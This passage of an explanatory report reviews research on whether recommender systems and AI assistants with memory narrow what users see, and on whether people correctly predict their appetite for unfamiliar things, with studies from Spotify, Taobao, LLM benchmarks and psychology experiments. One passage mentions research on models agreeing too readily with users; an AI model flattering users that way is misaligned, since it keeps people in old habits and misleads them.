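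Other parts of a platform can work against such suggestions. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) describes a system in which a language model wrote a profile of each user, listing interests that summed up the person's history and others the person might like to explore. People explored more new topics, but items from the exploratory interests reached users' screens 41% less often than items from the summaries, apparently because the ranking models that made the final selection gave them low scores. Meta had avoided this by reserving space for exploratory videos. An assistant that honours Hanna's request may need to do the same, because a later step that predicts what she will click on could otherwise filter out the unfamiliar items.

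*Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) addresses what people want a little more directly. Its system treats exploring and returning to the familiar as two intentions a person might have on a given visit, and it mixes recommendations to serve both. In a live test, the system raised the platform's measure of enjoyment by 0.09% and its daily users by 0.05%, or one extra person for every 2,000. An individual user would not notice a change this small, but the researchers point out that it matters commercially at the platform's scale.

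### Podcasts on Spotify

The tests so far added unfamiliar items to a personalised service. An experiment at Spotify did roughly the reverse, by personalising suggestions in a medium new to the users. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. For two weeks in 2019, all of them had a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen. One group's shelf held the podcasts most popular with people of the same age, gender and country, while the other group's held podcasts that a model had chosen based on each person's music history.

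Personalised shelves led to 28.90% more podcast listening. The increase came from more people trying podcasts, since those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer. The average rose only from 0.077 to 0.099 podcasts per person, so at least nine in ten people in each group played none.

To measure the variety in a person's listening, Holtz and colleagues used Shannon entropy:

entropy = −Σ s ln(s),

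where s is the share of listening that goes to each category, such as comedy or true crime, and the sum runs over the categories. Someone who only plays comedy scores 0, and someone who divides their listening equally between two categories scores about 0.69. Among people who played any podcasts, the average was 11.51% lower with personalised shelves.

The researchers say that comparison is not causal, because the personalised shelf drew in extra listeners who may have had narrower interests to begin with. They therefore separately estimated the effect on people who would have listened with either shelf, and found that personalisation lowered their entropy by 0.070, about the same amount. This estimate is causal only if age, gender and length of membership account for the relevant differences between these listeners and everyone else.

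When Holtz and colleagues included everybody, entropy rose by 21.16%, because people who listened to no podcasts had scored zero. So personalisation narrowed the listening of people who would have tried podcasts anyway, and got others to try one for the first time. Similarly, an assistant could suggest to Hanna a free jazz record with folk tunes in it, which she is more likely to play, or a wider spread of jazz that she will probably ignore.

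The differences between the groups faded quickly after the two weeks, which Holtz and colleagues take as a sign that brief exposure does not change people's habits. However, Spotify removed the shelf when the experiment ended, and in late May it gave everyone the personalised version in a less prominent place, so both groups then got the same kind of suggestions. The fading is good evidence that two weeks of different suggestions had little lasting effect, but it doesn't show what several years of them would do.

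### Do people with varied tastes stay longer?

Holtz and colleagues warn that Spotify might lose customers if people's listening narrows. They base this on *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (2020), in which Anderson, Maystre and colleagues analysed the listening of more than 100 million people. They placed every song on a mathematical map, with songs that often share a playlist close together, and measured how widely each person's listening spread. Among people who played similar amounts of music, those with the most varied listening were up to 25 percentage points less likely to have left Spotify a year later. The free users among them were up to 35 points more likely to have become paying subscribers.

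These are correlations. People who love music may both listen widely and keep paying for it, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that the variety in a person's listening is fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between scores a year apart. If variety mostly reflects what sort of listener someone is, a service could not expect to keep specialists as customers by giving them more varied music.

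Their findings about algorithms are also correlational. People's listening was more varied when they chose the music themselves than when Spotify chose it, and people whose listening broadened over the year had shifted towards listening from their own libraries and playlists. This might be because recommendations narrow people's taste, or because people turn to recommendations when they want more of the same.

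The study also includes a randomised experiment. For a week, Spotify varied the order of songs in decade-themed playlists for 540,000 users of its free version. Ranking songs by their similarity to a person's taste, instead of by popularity, raised listening by 26% among specialists and by 10% among people with varied tastes. Familiar-sounding music is therefore a safer choice for specialists than for people with varied tastes. The experiment did not test whether more variety makes people keep using Spotify.

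Research on the French service Deezer suggests that the link between algorithms and variety depends on the listener. In *Follow the guides*, Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (2021) examined a year of listening by 8,639 subscribers and grouped them by how they usually found music. Those who relied on the algorithm repeated songs most when it chose the music, while the majority, who picked their own music, repeated songs most when they chose it themselves.

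Part of this pattern probably arises simply because people repeat songs more in whichever mode they use most. Villermet and colleagues also counted how many different songs a person played, not how much the songs differed from one another, so playing fifty folk albums would count as varied listening. Still, their results make it hard to argue that recommendations narrow everyone's listening.

### Did people want the unfamiliar things?

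Nearly all of these outcomes measure engagement or retention. They show that people will tolerate unfamiliar items, and sometimes come back for more, but not that anyone had wished for them. A person can get hooked on videos about sea life without having wanted a new interest.

The averages could also hide large differences between people. Suppose one user in twenty strongly wants unfamiliar things and uses a service 10% more when it provides them, while everyone else is mildly annoyed and uses it 0.5% less. Average use would rise by 0.025%, which most tests could not distinguish from zero. The experimenters could not look for this pattern because they had no record of which users wanted unfamiliar things.

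Chen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations?*, showed each of 3,039 Taobao users one product and asked them to rate it on nine statements. They analysed 2,348 of the responses. Serendipity was the best predictor of satisfaction, with a standardised coefficient of 0.31, compared with 0.27 for relevance and 0.08 for novelty. Whether a product was new to people made little difference to their satisfaction once the researchers had accounted for the other ratings.

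Chen and colleagues describe these links as causal, but they found them in answers that the same people gave at the same time. Some of the connection also comes from the wording of the questions. They measured serendipity by asking whether the product was "a pleasant surprise", and someone who finds a product pleasant will probably also say they are satisfied with it.

The comparison of algorithms is stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned each person to an algorithm. One recommended the most popular product, another favoured relevance, a third favoured novelty by looking outside the person's usual categories, and the last was designed to combine novelty with relevance. People were most satisfied with the combined algorithm's choices, which they also rated as the most novel, relevant and timely. They found the popular product the most unexpected and were least satisfied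 with it, so unexpectedness alone does not please people.

However, the combined algorithm scored no higher than the others when people rated how different the product was from the types of thing they had bought before. Its advantage may therefore have come mostly from good timing and a good match to people's interests, rather than from unfamiliarity. People can also judge most of the products, such as clothes and toys, at a glance, whereas they may need to hear free jazz several times before they can judge it.

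The survey also included a ten-question test of curiosity, the closest any of this research comes to measuring a wish for the unfamiliar. Curious people were slightly more likely to regard a novel product as a pleasant surprise, and to be satisfied with a surprising one. But curiosity is a general trait, and Hanna might score low on the test and still want to get out of her rut.

A service whose goal is engagement can end up withdrawing unfamiliar things from someone who asked for them. Meta's system counted every exploratory video that a person ignored as a failure for its creator, and it showed that creator less often as the failures added up. Hanna ignored free jazz and Portuguese poetry for two months, so a system of that kind would count both as explored enough to stop showing them to her.

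## Do today's AI assistants narrow what their users see?

In tests, today's AI assistants do narrow what their users see. An assistant that can draw on stored facts about a user gives a narrower range of answers, even to questions that have little to do with those facts. Assistants without memory repeat themselves too, and models from different companies often make the same suggestions to everybody. Researchers know much less about how this affects real users over months, because most tests put questions to models and count the different answers.

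### From a stored preference to a narrower answer

Assistant memory usually works in four steps. A language model reads a finished conversation and writes down what seems worth keeping, such as "likes crime novels". The system stores these notes. When the user later asks a question, the system looks for notes that resemble the question and adds them to the text the model reads. The model then chooses the words of its reply by probability, and the notes make some words more probable.

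Commercial assistants often skip the search for relevant notes and give the model every stored note in one long list, whatever the question, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Searching can also retrieve irrelevant notes, because it selects those that resemble the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes strongly rhythmic music and asks for something to fall asleep to. The system retrieves the note about the user's taste because it and the request are both about music, and the model may then suggest fast tracks.

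Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, found a real conversation in which a French-speaking music lover told a chatbot what the jazz guitarist Pat Metheny meant to her. They gave it to several memory systems, mixed in with unrelated conversations, and then asked models to name one musician to represent a country at a diplomatic event. The table shows how strong the effect can be, with ten replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna in each condition.

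| What the model received | Musicians named in ten replies | Class entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | Yo-Yo Ma 7, Fela Kuti 1, A. R. Rahman 1, Burna Boy 1 | 1.36 |
| The question and the full history | Yo-Yo Ma 6, Angélique Kidjo 2, Youssou N'Dour 1, Herbie Hancock 1 | 1.57 |
| The question and notes from a system called MemoryOS | Pat Metheny 9, Stromae 1 | 0.47 |
| The question and notes or passages from any of four other systems | Pat Metheny 10 | 0 |

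In several of the replies, Metheny, who is American, represented France. The listener had valued him for opening new musical horizons, yet four of the five systems would have recommended him to her again every time.

Class entropy measures how varied a set of replies is. It is the measure Holtz and colleagues used for podcasts, with classes of replies in place of podcast categories and logarithms to base 2. A judge model puts two replies in the same class if someone who had read one would gain little from the other. For ten replies, entropy ranges from 0, when all are in one class, to 3.32, when each is in its own. When GPT-5.6-Luna saw only the question, one class held 70% of the replies and three held 10% each, so the entropy was −0.7 log₂(0.7) − 3 × 0.1 log₂(0.1) ≈ 1.36.

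### A thousand cases

Tan and colleagues built 1,000 such cases from two public collections of chatbot conversations. For each preference, a language model wrote a question about the same category in a different setting, so that the preferred item was a possible answer but not the obvious one. They hid the original conversation among up to 50 unrelated ones. Six models then answered each question ten times with no history, with the full history, and with each of the five memory systems.

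Class entropy was 34.7% lower on average with the memory systems than with the full history, and 34.1% lower than with no history. With memory, the model gave the same answer all ten times in about a third of cases, compared with 6% when it saw only the question. The mem0 system, which reduces conversations to short facts, narrowed the answers most. MemoryOS and a simple search that returned whole conversations narrowed them least.

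When models were given the full history, which included the same preference, their answers were on average about as varied as with no history, so including the preference was not enough to narrow them. The memory systems narrowed the answers by picking the preference out of a long history and putting it right next to the question.

Hanna would ask her question once and see one answer. The repetition still affects her, because it makes that answer likely to be something she already likes and to be the same when she asks again next month.

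The effect is probably smaller for everyday questions. Tan and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered in varied ways without memory, and to which the preferred item was a natural answer, which left plenty of room for narrowing. The effect also tended to weaken as histories grew. With a system called A-Mem, the original conversation alone reduced the number of different answers in ten by 1.39, but by only 0.54 when 100 unrelated conversations were added to the history. Someone who has discussed many subjects with an assistant for years may notice less narrowing than a new user.

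### What happens when someone asks for variety?

Tan and colleagues also told the model that it was "a producer of unique answers" and should try to give each user a novel one, but this had little effect. Rewording the question ten times helped more, but answers with memory were still less varied than answers without it. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not close the gap either.

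This is discouraging for anyone who hopes an assistant will do as it is told, but the experiment did not test a request like Hanna's. The instruction did not mention the user's tastes, and a model working from one conversation has no information about the answers other people received. A request for "things I would never pick for myself" is easier to act on, because the assistant can use the stored preferences as a list of things to avoid. None of the conditions included a user's own long-standing wish for the unfamiliar in the notes.

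The researchers' selection rules would have excluded such a wish. They wanted preferences that point to one item in a class, such as Python among programming languages, and they rejected those that describe a manner or a degree. They also left out passing moods and one-off requests. The rules make sense for a benchmark, but a commercial memory system with similar ones might store "reads crime novels" and discard "is in a rut". The assistant would then have a record of Hanna's first-order preference but not of her second-order wish. If her assistant has a settings page, she could write the wish there, but the model would still have to follow it.

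### Useful options left out

A narrower range of answers can be better, as when an assistant leaves desserts containing nuts out of its suggestions for someone with a nut allergy. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to measure whether assistants leave out things that the particular user would find useful.

They combined 50 user profiles with 100 requests for advice and pooled all the models' answers, which gave about 20 options for each request. For every profile, a language model then marked the options that would be useful to that person. Human checkers agreed with its choices about 84% of the time. The researchers calculated two main measures:

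coverage = options suggested / all options in the pool

useful-item recall = useful options suggested / all useful options

Suppose Hanna asks an assistant how to spend her free evenings. There are 20 options, and 10 would suit her. The assistant suggests five, including four that would suit her. It has shown her 5 of the 20 options, a coverage of 25%, and 4 of the 10 that would suit her, a useful-item recall of 40%.

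Across 13 models, average useful-item recall was 81% without personal information. It was 43% when the model was given a profile of the user, 55% when it could retrieve past conversations, and 40% with both. Wang and colleagues report an overall average degradation of 41.7%, but this figure is in percentage points, and recall roughly halved in relative terms. Recall fell for every model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest score with both kinds of information, at 22%.

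The size of the fall is somewhat uncertain. In a separate statistical analysis of 800 scores, the researchers estimated that a profile lowered recall by 0.055 and retrieved conversations lowered it by 0.025. If those scores run from 0 to 1, as recall does, the falls are only 5.5 and 2.5 percentage points, and the researchers do not explain in the main text why the two analyses differ. In both analyses, personal information reduces recall, and profiles reduce it more than past conversations do.

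Which options were missing also depended on the person's gender, age and physical health, and the researchers found that the omissions followed social stereotypes. An assistant can therefore narrow its suggestions based on what it associates with people like Hanna, as well as on what she has chosen herself.

The users in this test were profiles taken from Reddit posts or generated by software, with invented conversation histories, so none of them could say whether they missed anything. This matters especially for unfamiliar things, because a model that judges usefulness from a profile full of crime novels might not count Portuguese poetry as useful to Hanna. The test would then overlook the omissions she minds most.

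Wang and colleagues then asked five of the models to consider, before answering, whether they needed the personal information. The models brought up fewer irrelevant personal details. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding them, for example, rose from 15.6 to 91 out of 100. Useful-item recall rose by only 5.5 to 14.2 points. An assistant can evidently stop mentioning Hanna's crime novels and still leave out most of the same options.

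### Knowing when a preference is irrelevant

Models are also poor at recognising when a preference is irrelevant to a question. Feng and colleagues gave people and models a question and one stored preference, and asked whether the answer should ignore the preference, take it into account or let it dominate. When the right choice was to ignore it, people got 86% of cases right. Four models scored between 6% and 38%, even with instructions to judge whether the preference applied. GPT-5, the newest of the four, scored 12%.

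Those models are now out of date, but the problem persists. Of the six models in the more recent test by Tan and colleagues, GPT-6-Sol gave the most varied answers without memory, and its answers also narrowed the most with memory.

Feng and colleagues had some success with a method in which the model imagines how the user would have phrased each thing they might mean, then compares that with the actual request. If Hanna had wanted another crime novel, she would probably have asked for one, so a request for "something to read" suggests that she is open to other things. In a test on cases where a large commercial assistant had failed, the model judged every stored preference correctly in 73% of cases with this method, compared with 48% with an ordinary prompt. Adding a reminder to check for relevance to the ordinary prompt lowered the figure to 13%, so telling a model to be careful with memory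 can make its judgements worse.

A simpler remedy is to sort the notes under headings such as health, work and family. Hannoon and colleagues tried this with seven models. In the best version, the share of answers showing the influence of notes from unrelated areas of life fell by 8.8 percentage points from 56.2%, and the models became slightly better at using relevant notes. Sorting would do little for Hanna, because her crime novels belong under the heading she is asking about.

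Her request doesn't fit any of the three choices in Feng and colleagues' test either. She wants the assistant to use her preference in order to steer away from it. An assistant that merely ignored her reading history might well suggest a crime novel, since so many people like them.

### The same suggestions for everyone

Without memory, an assistant gives the answers its model tends to give everyone. In the diplomatic example, the assistant named Pat Metheny ten times with the notes and Yo-Yo Ma seven times without them. The answers without the notes were more varied, but a listener who wants to discover somebody new may gain little from hearing about one of the world's most famous cellists.

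*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measured this tendency in 20 models, none of which had any information about a user. The researchers asked each question ten times and counted the answers that differed enough for a user to benefit from seeing more than one. GPT-4o averaged 2.9 different answers per question and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.8. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five replies printed in the paper. Eight of the researchers answered the same question, and each named a different car.

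Zhang and colleagues recognise that the comparison is slightly unfair. One person asked ten times would probably name the same car each time, and nobody would call that a fault. Consistency is a problem in an assistant because so many people consult the same one. If they each asked a different friend instead, they would hear about more cars between them.

Consulting a different company's assistant may not help much. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and compared the answers using a standard similarity score with a maximum of 1. Answers to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 when they came from different models, and usually scored above 0.8 when they came from the same model. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of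 the metaphors described time as a river, and a smaller group described it as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are too low a baseline for similarity. Two metaphors about time share a subject, length and style even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. They found that answers expressing different ideas in response to the same request typically have a similarity score of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

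The critics also counted the metaphors and found rivers in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers shared by the original researchers. They dispute the claim that the answers form two clusters, because weavers were fairly rare and many other minor ideas appeared, but by their own count the models heavily favour one idea.

It is unclear whether people would do better, because the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for comparison but gave up because they suspected AI had written most of them.

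An assistant can give different users similar answers, and its memory can narrow what each user sees. These are separate problems, and reducing one can make the other worse. If an assistant remembers that one user loves Pat Metheny and another loves Fela Kuti, its answers to them will differ more than before, but each user will hear about fewer musicians.

Sameness could also affect people who ask for something unusual. If models have a stock answer to "surprise me", as they do to "write a metaphor about time", they may recommend the same Malian guitarist to Hanna and thousands of others. He would be unfamiliar to Hanna, so her wish would be satisfied, but a culture in which everybody discovers the same guitarist is not very varied.

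Asking for originality in general terms has limited effect here too. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for unique answers, with the same instruction that later failed in *MemBubble*, was only marginally effective. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other wordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Among the answers they could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest wordings. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could easily have been due to chance.

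Asking again worked much better. When Zhang and colleagues kept each answer in the conversation and requested a different one, three leading models gave about as many different answers as the eight researchers had. This suggests that an assistant could use a record of its past suggestions to steer new ones away from them. For Hanna's purposes, that may be more valuable than a record of what she likes, which pulls suggestions towards her existing tastes, although none of these experiments tested this over months.

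### What studies of people have found

People can also narrow what they see by the questions they ask. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) describes two early experiments in which people researched a controversial topic, such as universal health care, with either an ordinary search engine or a conversational one. In the first experiment, with 115 people, both search engines drew on the same balanced collection of documents, but people who used the conversational one asked questions that leaned more towards their existing opinions. In the second, with 213 people, a system that shared the user's opinion made this bias worse.

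The systems in those experiments are now old and had no long-term memory, but the result still shows that a balanced collection does not ensure balanced reading when people choose the questions. Hanna's case differs in that she is asking for what she doesn't know, whereas the participants were looking up a topic they already had views on.

Later studies of assistants with memory have concentrated on other effects. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) is a study of how readily models agree with their users, in which 38 people from American colleges used a chatbot for two weeks. An assistant that agreed too readily could keep someone in their old habits by praising every familiar choice, but measuring agreement does not show how many different things a person hears about.

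The largest trial, Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 992 people to an assistant with a memory of their earlier conversations, one with a summary of a questionnaire they had filled in, or one with no information about them. Each person talked to it about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. How close people felt to the assistant, and how competent and useful they found it, changed mainly because they kept using it, whichever version they had. Personalisation did affect how they sought advice and how much they disclosed.

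That is a reason to be careful about blaming memory for everything that happens while people use an assistant. But Akbulut and colleagues did not set out to measure the range of advice people received, and five days of conversation about one subject would be a short test. The evidence that memory narrows suggestions therefore still comes from models answering researchers' questions.

### What developers say they want

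Developers have published aims that seem to favour Hanna. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic writes that it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, and not to serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but Anthropic wants Claude to respond differently if the person has said they want to improve their skills. It also wants Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity.

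In the 2025 versions of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to pursue the company's revenue as a goal in itself and not to flatter users. This would rule out an assistant that kept recommending crime novels to Hanna so that she stays subscribed. The Model Spec gives less guidance on an assistant that does this because it has a note that she likes crime novels.

The memory systems in these tests narrowed the answers as a side effect of finding notes that resembled the question. None was designed to hold users' attention. A developer could therefore sincerely follow its principles on engagement and still release an assistant that narrows what its users see. When Wang and colleagues supplied profiles and histories, useful-item recall fell from 86% to 35% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 87% to 35% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The companies' own memory features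 may do better, since the researchers built the set-up themselves. But an assistant can't act on what Hanna would endorse on reflection unless it has kept her request, and a memory system that stores tastes and drops passing moods may already have discarded it.

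## Do people know whether they would welcome the unfamiliar?

Even if an assistant kept Hanna's request and acted on it, she could be wrong about what she wants. When she says "Show me things I would never pick", she is predicting that she will be glad to have seen them, and people often get such predictions wrong. The request may also just be a flattering description of herself as someone with wide tastes. In experiments with snacks, songs and museum visits, people overrated variety and underrated what they already knew. But studies of commuting, life decisions and politics suggest that people try too few new things.

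### Planning more variety than one wants

In *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior* (1990), Itamar Simonson had people choose snacks to eat on three different days. Of those who chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with only 9% of those who chose each snack on the day they ate it.

Read and Loewenstein (1995), who report those figures in *Diversification Bias*, repeated the experiment with 378 students. The students chose which of six snacks, such as Snickers bars and tortilla chips, to eat in three weekly classes. The researchers varied the conditions to find out why people plan so much variety.

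| How students chose | Three different snacks | Average number of kinds |
|---|---|---|
| One each week, without knowing about later choices | 8% | 1.61 |
| One each week, with a reminder of earlier choices | 16% | 1.66 |
| One now, with a prediction of the other two | 31% | 1.94 |
| All three in advance | 45% | 2.27 |
| All three in advance, after tasting every snack | 46% | 2.29 |

Tasting the snacks did not reduce the variety students planned, so uncertainty about what they liked does not seem to explain why they planned it. Reminding students who chose week by week of what they had eaten made little difference, so losing track does not seem to explain why they chose less variety.

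The researchers also asked the students who had chosen in advance whether, on the day, they would rather have something else. Of the 84 who gave complete answers, 37 changed their minds at least once, and 31 of those 37 wanted less variety than they had planned. The other 47 were content with their plans, so the mistake was common, but most students did not make it.

Read and Loewenstein offer two explanations. People seem to imagine the time between snacks as shorter than it is, so they expect to be tired of a favourite that they will be ready for again. Students who planned two of one snack and one of another usually put the odd one in the middle, as if they would need a break from their favourite. People also treat choices made together as a set that ought to be mixed. On Halloween, the researchers offered children two similar kinds of chocolate bar. All 13 children who took two bars at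 one house took one of each. Of the 25 who took one bar at each of two neighbouring houses, 12 ended up with different bars, about as many as if they had picked at random.

Hanna would therefore probably choose more adventurous records if an assistant asked her on Sunday to pick five for the week than if it asked her every evening. People in the film-choice studies picked more demanding films for later, which is some reason to trust choices made ahead of time, but the snack experiments are a reason to be wary of such choices.

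The students who predicted their later choices fell in between. The 29 or so whose later choices the researchers could compare ate about as much variety as they had predicted, although nobody reminded them. Read and Loewenstein suspect that the prediction had become a plan. If so, asking Hanna what she will listen to next week might make her a little more likely to follow through.

Shoppers behave similarly with their own money. In *The Influence of Purchase Quantity and Display Format on Consumer Preference*, Simonson and Winer (1992) studied supermarket records of yogurt purchases. They found that people who bought more pots at once were more likely to include flavours they didn't usually buy, but also more likely to stick to their regular brands.

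### Underrating the familiar

People also choose variety when they are about to consume it. In *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety*, Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999) report several experiments in which people switched from a favourite to options they liked less, and enjoyed those less than they would have enjoyed repeating the favourite. The researchers found no evidence that the less-liked options made up for this by making the favourite seem better afterwards.

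Repetition can become tiresome. In one of those experiments, people heard 45 seconds of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession, and they enjoyed it clearly less after the sixth play. But few people listen like that, and a later paper, *Is variety the spice of life*, argues that the value of variety depends on how fast people consume things.

Ratner and colleagues found that people looked back more favourably on varied sequences, even ones that included items they liked less. This would make Hanna's later judgement that she was glad of a varied month somewhat suspect. However, Brown and Feinberg (2004) re-analysed the data in *A Variety of Effects* and found that variety affected enjoyment more strongly than the original analysis had suggested. The preference in memory remained, but they propose that it may come from how people experienced the sequences at the time, in which case it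 may not be a mistake.

*Which Is Better* (2001), by Read, Antonides and colleagues, describes the experiment closest to Hanna's music. People chose two audio tracks to hear one after the other. They liked the less varied pairs most, but were more likely to pick a varied pair when they chose both tracks at once.

In *Enjoy It Again*, O'Brien (2019) tested people's forecasts in seven studies with 3,356 participants. In three of them, people visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others did it again. The predictions were too low every time, even when enjoyment did fall. Museum visitors expected to enjoy a second visit less, but those who went again enjoyed both visits equally (Chicago Booth, *Time May Be the Best Treatment for Jealousy*).

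In another study, people watched a short virtual walking tour of a city and could then either watch it again or see a different city. Ninety-two percent chose a different city, and most would give up some of their participation payment (12% on average) to avoid the repeat. In O'Brien's last two studies, people paid to avoid repeats that would have been at least as enjoyable as the new alternative.

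The likely reason is that people think they have seen everything after one visit, when a complex exhibit still has plenty to discover. The error was larger for more complex things. This suggests Hanna might get out of her rut partly by listening again to a folk album she thinks she knows. But O'Brien tested about one repetition of something people had just encountered, whereas Hanna may be on her two-hundredth crime novel. None of these experiments shows what happens when someone spends months with an unfamiliar kind of music.

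The basic snack result has held up well in repeated tests. Independent researchers have done less to check the evidence on repeats. O'Brien's later review, *Bored?*, cites two further supporting papers but describes this line of work as coming from his own laboratory.

### Variety for show

People's appetite for variety depends partly on whether they are with others. In *Sequential Variety-Seeking in Group Settings*, Ariely describes three studies of what real groups ordered. At lunch, people at the same table chose more varied dishes than random draws from all the diners' orders would have produced. In the beer study, the effect disappeared when people had to order strictly as individuals. In the wine study, people were partly gathering information and partly trying to look unique. The paper's subtitle, "Taking the Road Less Traveled and Less Enjoyed", suggests that they enjoyed their choices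 less as a result.

People may also want to impress themselves. Keinan and Kivetz (2010) propose that people are attracted to some activities as a way to collect new experiences and build an "experiential CV", and they trace this to a desire to use time productively. Hanna has only her assistant to impress, but she may still like to think of herself as someone who listens to free jazz.

She can care about her self-image and still be sincere in her wish, since any second-order preference involves some concern of that kind. A problem arises if she wants to have read Portuguese poetry but doesn't want to read it. An assistant could then serve her with a good summary and a list of titles, while sending her the poems every week would only make her feel guilty.

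### Trying too little

In February 2014, a strike on the London Underground forced many commuters to find another way to work. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2017) found that a significant fraction of them had not been using their best route. About one commuter in 20 stuck with a new route after the strike, according to the researchers' summary, *The upside of London Tube strikes* (2015).

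The effect was stronger for people living where the Underground map distorts distances more, so poor information was part of the problem. The effort of looking for a route seems too small to explain the rest, and the researchers conclude that people normally experiment too little. The mathematics magazine Plus quotes Larcom as saying that the lasting benefit to the few who found a better route outweighed the inconvenience to the many.

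This is good evidence because commuters could easily have gone back to their old routes. But it comes from one strike, and most commuters did not end up with a new route. None of them had asked for a change, so the study can't be used to tell whether people who say they want change are right.

Steven Levitt tested larger changes in *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020). He set up a website where undecided people tossed a virtual coin to decide. Heads usually meant making a change, such as quitting a job, and tails meant leaving things as they were. He analysed 22,511 tosses and surveyed people two and six months later.

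Comparing people who changed with people who didn't would be misleading, because they differ in other ways. Levitt therefore used the coin, which sorts people at random:

effect of changing = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails).

For important decisions, getting heads raised the share of people who made the change by 11 percentage points. Changing raised happiness after six months by an estimated 2.15 points, on a scale of 1 to 10 according to Levitt's 2016 working paper. This implies that everyone who got heads was, on average, about 0.24 points happier than everyone who got tails. For less important decisions, such as whether to dye one's hair, changing had no clear effect on happiness.

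The figure of 2.15 has a standard error of 0.65, so anything from about 0.9 to 3.4 is plausible. The estimate for quitting a job is 5.2 points, which is hard to believe on a 10-point scale. Levitt also asked participants' friends how happy the participants seemed, but too few answered to confirm or contradict the estimated effect of changing. The participants were mostly young, male and well educated, and many were fans of his *Freakonomics* work. They were also already torn over a particular change. His results support giving such people a push, but not suggesting a divorce to someone who has said only that she is in a rut.

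Two months after an important decision, it was still unclear whether making a change had affected people's happiness, but those who had made one were much more likely to think they had decided correctly. People who made minor changes also tended to think their choice was right, without becoming measurably happier.

### Views people expect to hate

In politics, for example, people avoid the unfamiliar because they expect it to be unpleasant. In their meta-analysis *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, Hart, Albarracín and colleagues pooled the results of many studies and found a moderate preference for information that supports what people already think or do.

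Dorison, Minson and Rogers (2019), in *Selective Exposure Partly Relies on Faulty Affective Forecasts*, found in five studies with 2,455 participants that people overestimate how bad opposing views will make them feel. Hillary Clinton's voters made this mistake about watching Donald Trump's inaugural address and reading statements by his voters. Democrats and Republicans made it about speeches by senators of the other party. Participants also expected to disagree with their opponents more than they did. When the researchers corrected people's forecasts, their tendency to avoid the other side fell by 24% to 34%.

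Most of the avoidance therefore remained, and people may have other reasons for it. In a review, Minson and Dorison consider threats to self-image, mental effort, and the illusion that one's own view is objective. They find the best evidence for the illusion of objectivity.

Assistants would also be rash to tell every user that the other side will upset them less than they fear. Dolan (2024), in *Most voters overestimated the emotional impact of 2020 presidential results*, reports on a related study in which most people overestimated how strongly they would feel about the election result. But Trump supporters with especially negative beliefs about Joe Biden felt worse than they had expected.

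### Why people can err in both directions

These findings look contradictory, but they concern different goods. The students already knew what a Snickers bar tastes like, so they learned little by choosing something else. The commuters did not know their alternatives, and one who found a better route could use it every day. As a rough rule,

value of a trial = (chance of finding something better × gain per use × future uses) − cost of trying.

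Suppose a commuter has a one-in-20 chance of finding a route that is three minutes faster, and she will make 400 more trips. She can expect to save 0.05 × 3 × 400 = 60 minutes, so a trial that takes an extra 15 minutes is well worth it, although it will probably fail. But a student who has already tasted all six snacks has almost no chance of discovering a new favourite, so picking one she likes less is just a small loss.

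The rule supports trying new things and keeping the ones that work, not endless variety. The commuters who gained from the strike did not keep changing lines every day afterwards. Hanna may be right that she should try free jazz, but she may not enjoy a different genre every night as she expects.

She could also be making both forecasting errors. She may overestimate how much folk music would bore her, as O'Brien's museum visitors overestimated their boredom, and how much she would dislike free jazz, as the voters did with the speeches. The first error would lead her to ask for unfamiliar music, and the second would lead her to skip it. That would fit her two months of behaviour rather well, though nobody has tested whether the voters' error extends to difficult music.

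The experiments with snacks and audio tracks give reason to be wary of long, varied playlists chosen in advance. They provide little evidence about music that people need to hear several times before they like it, because a pair of tracks is not enough time to acquire a taste. The commuting study supports trying a few unfamiliar records, but a commuter can time a journey, whereas Hanna may not know after one hearing whether she has found something better.

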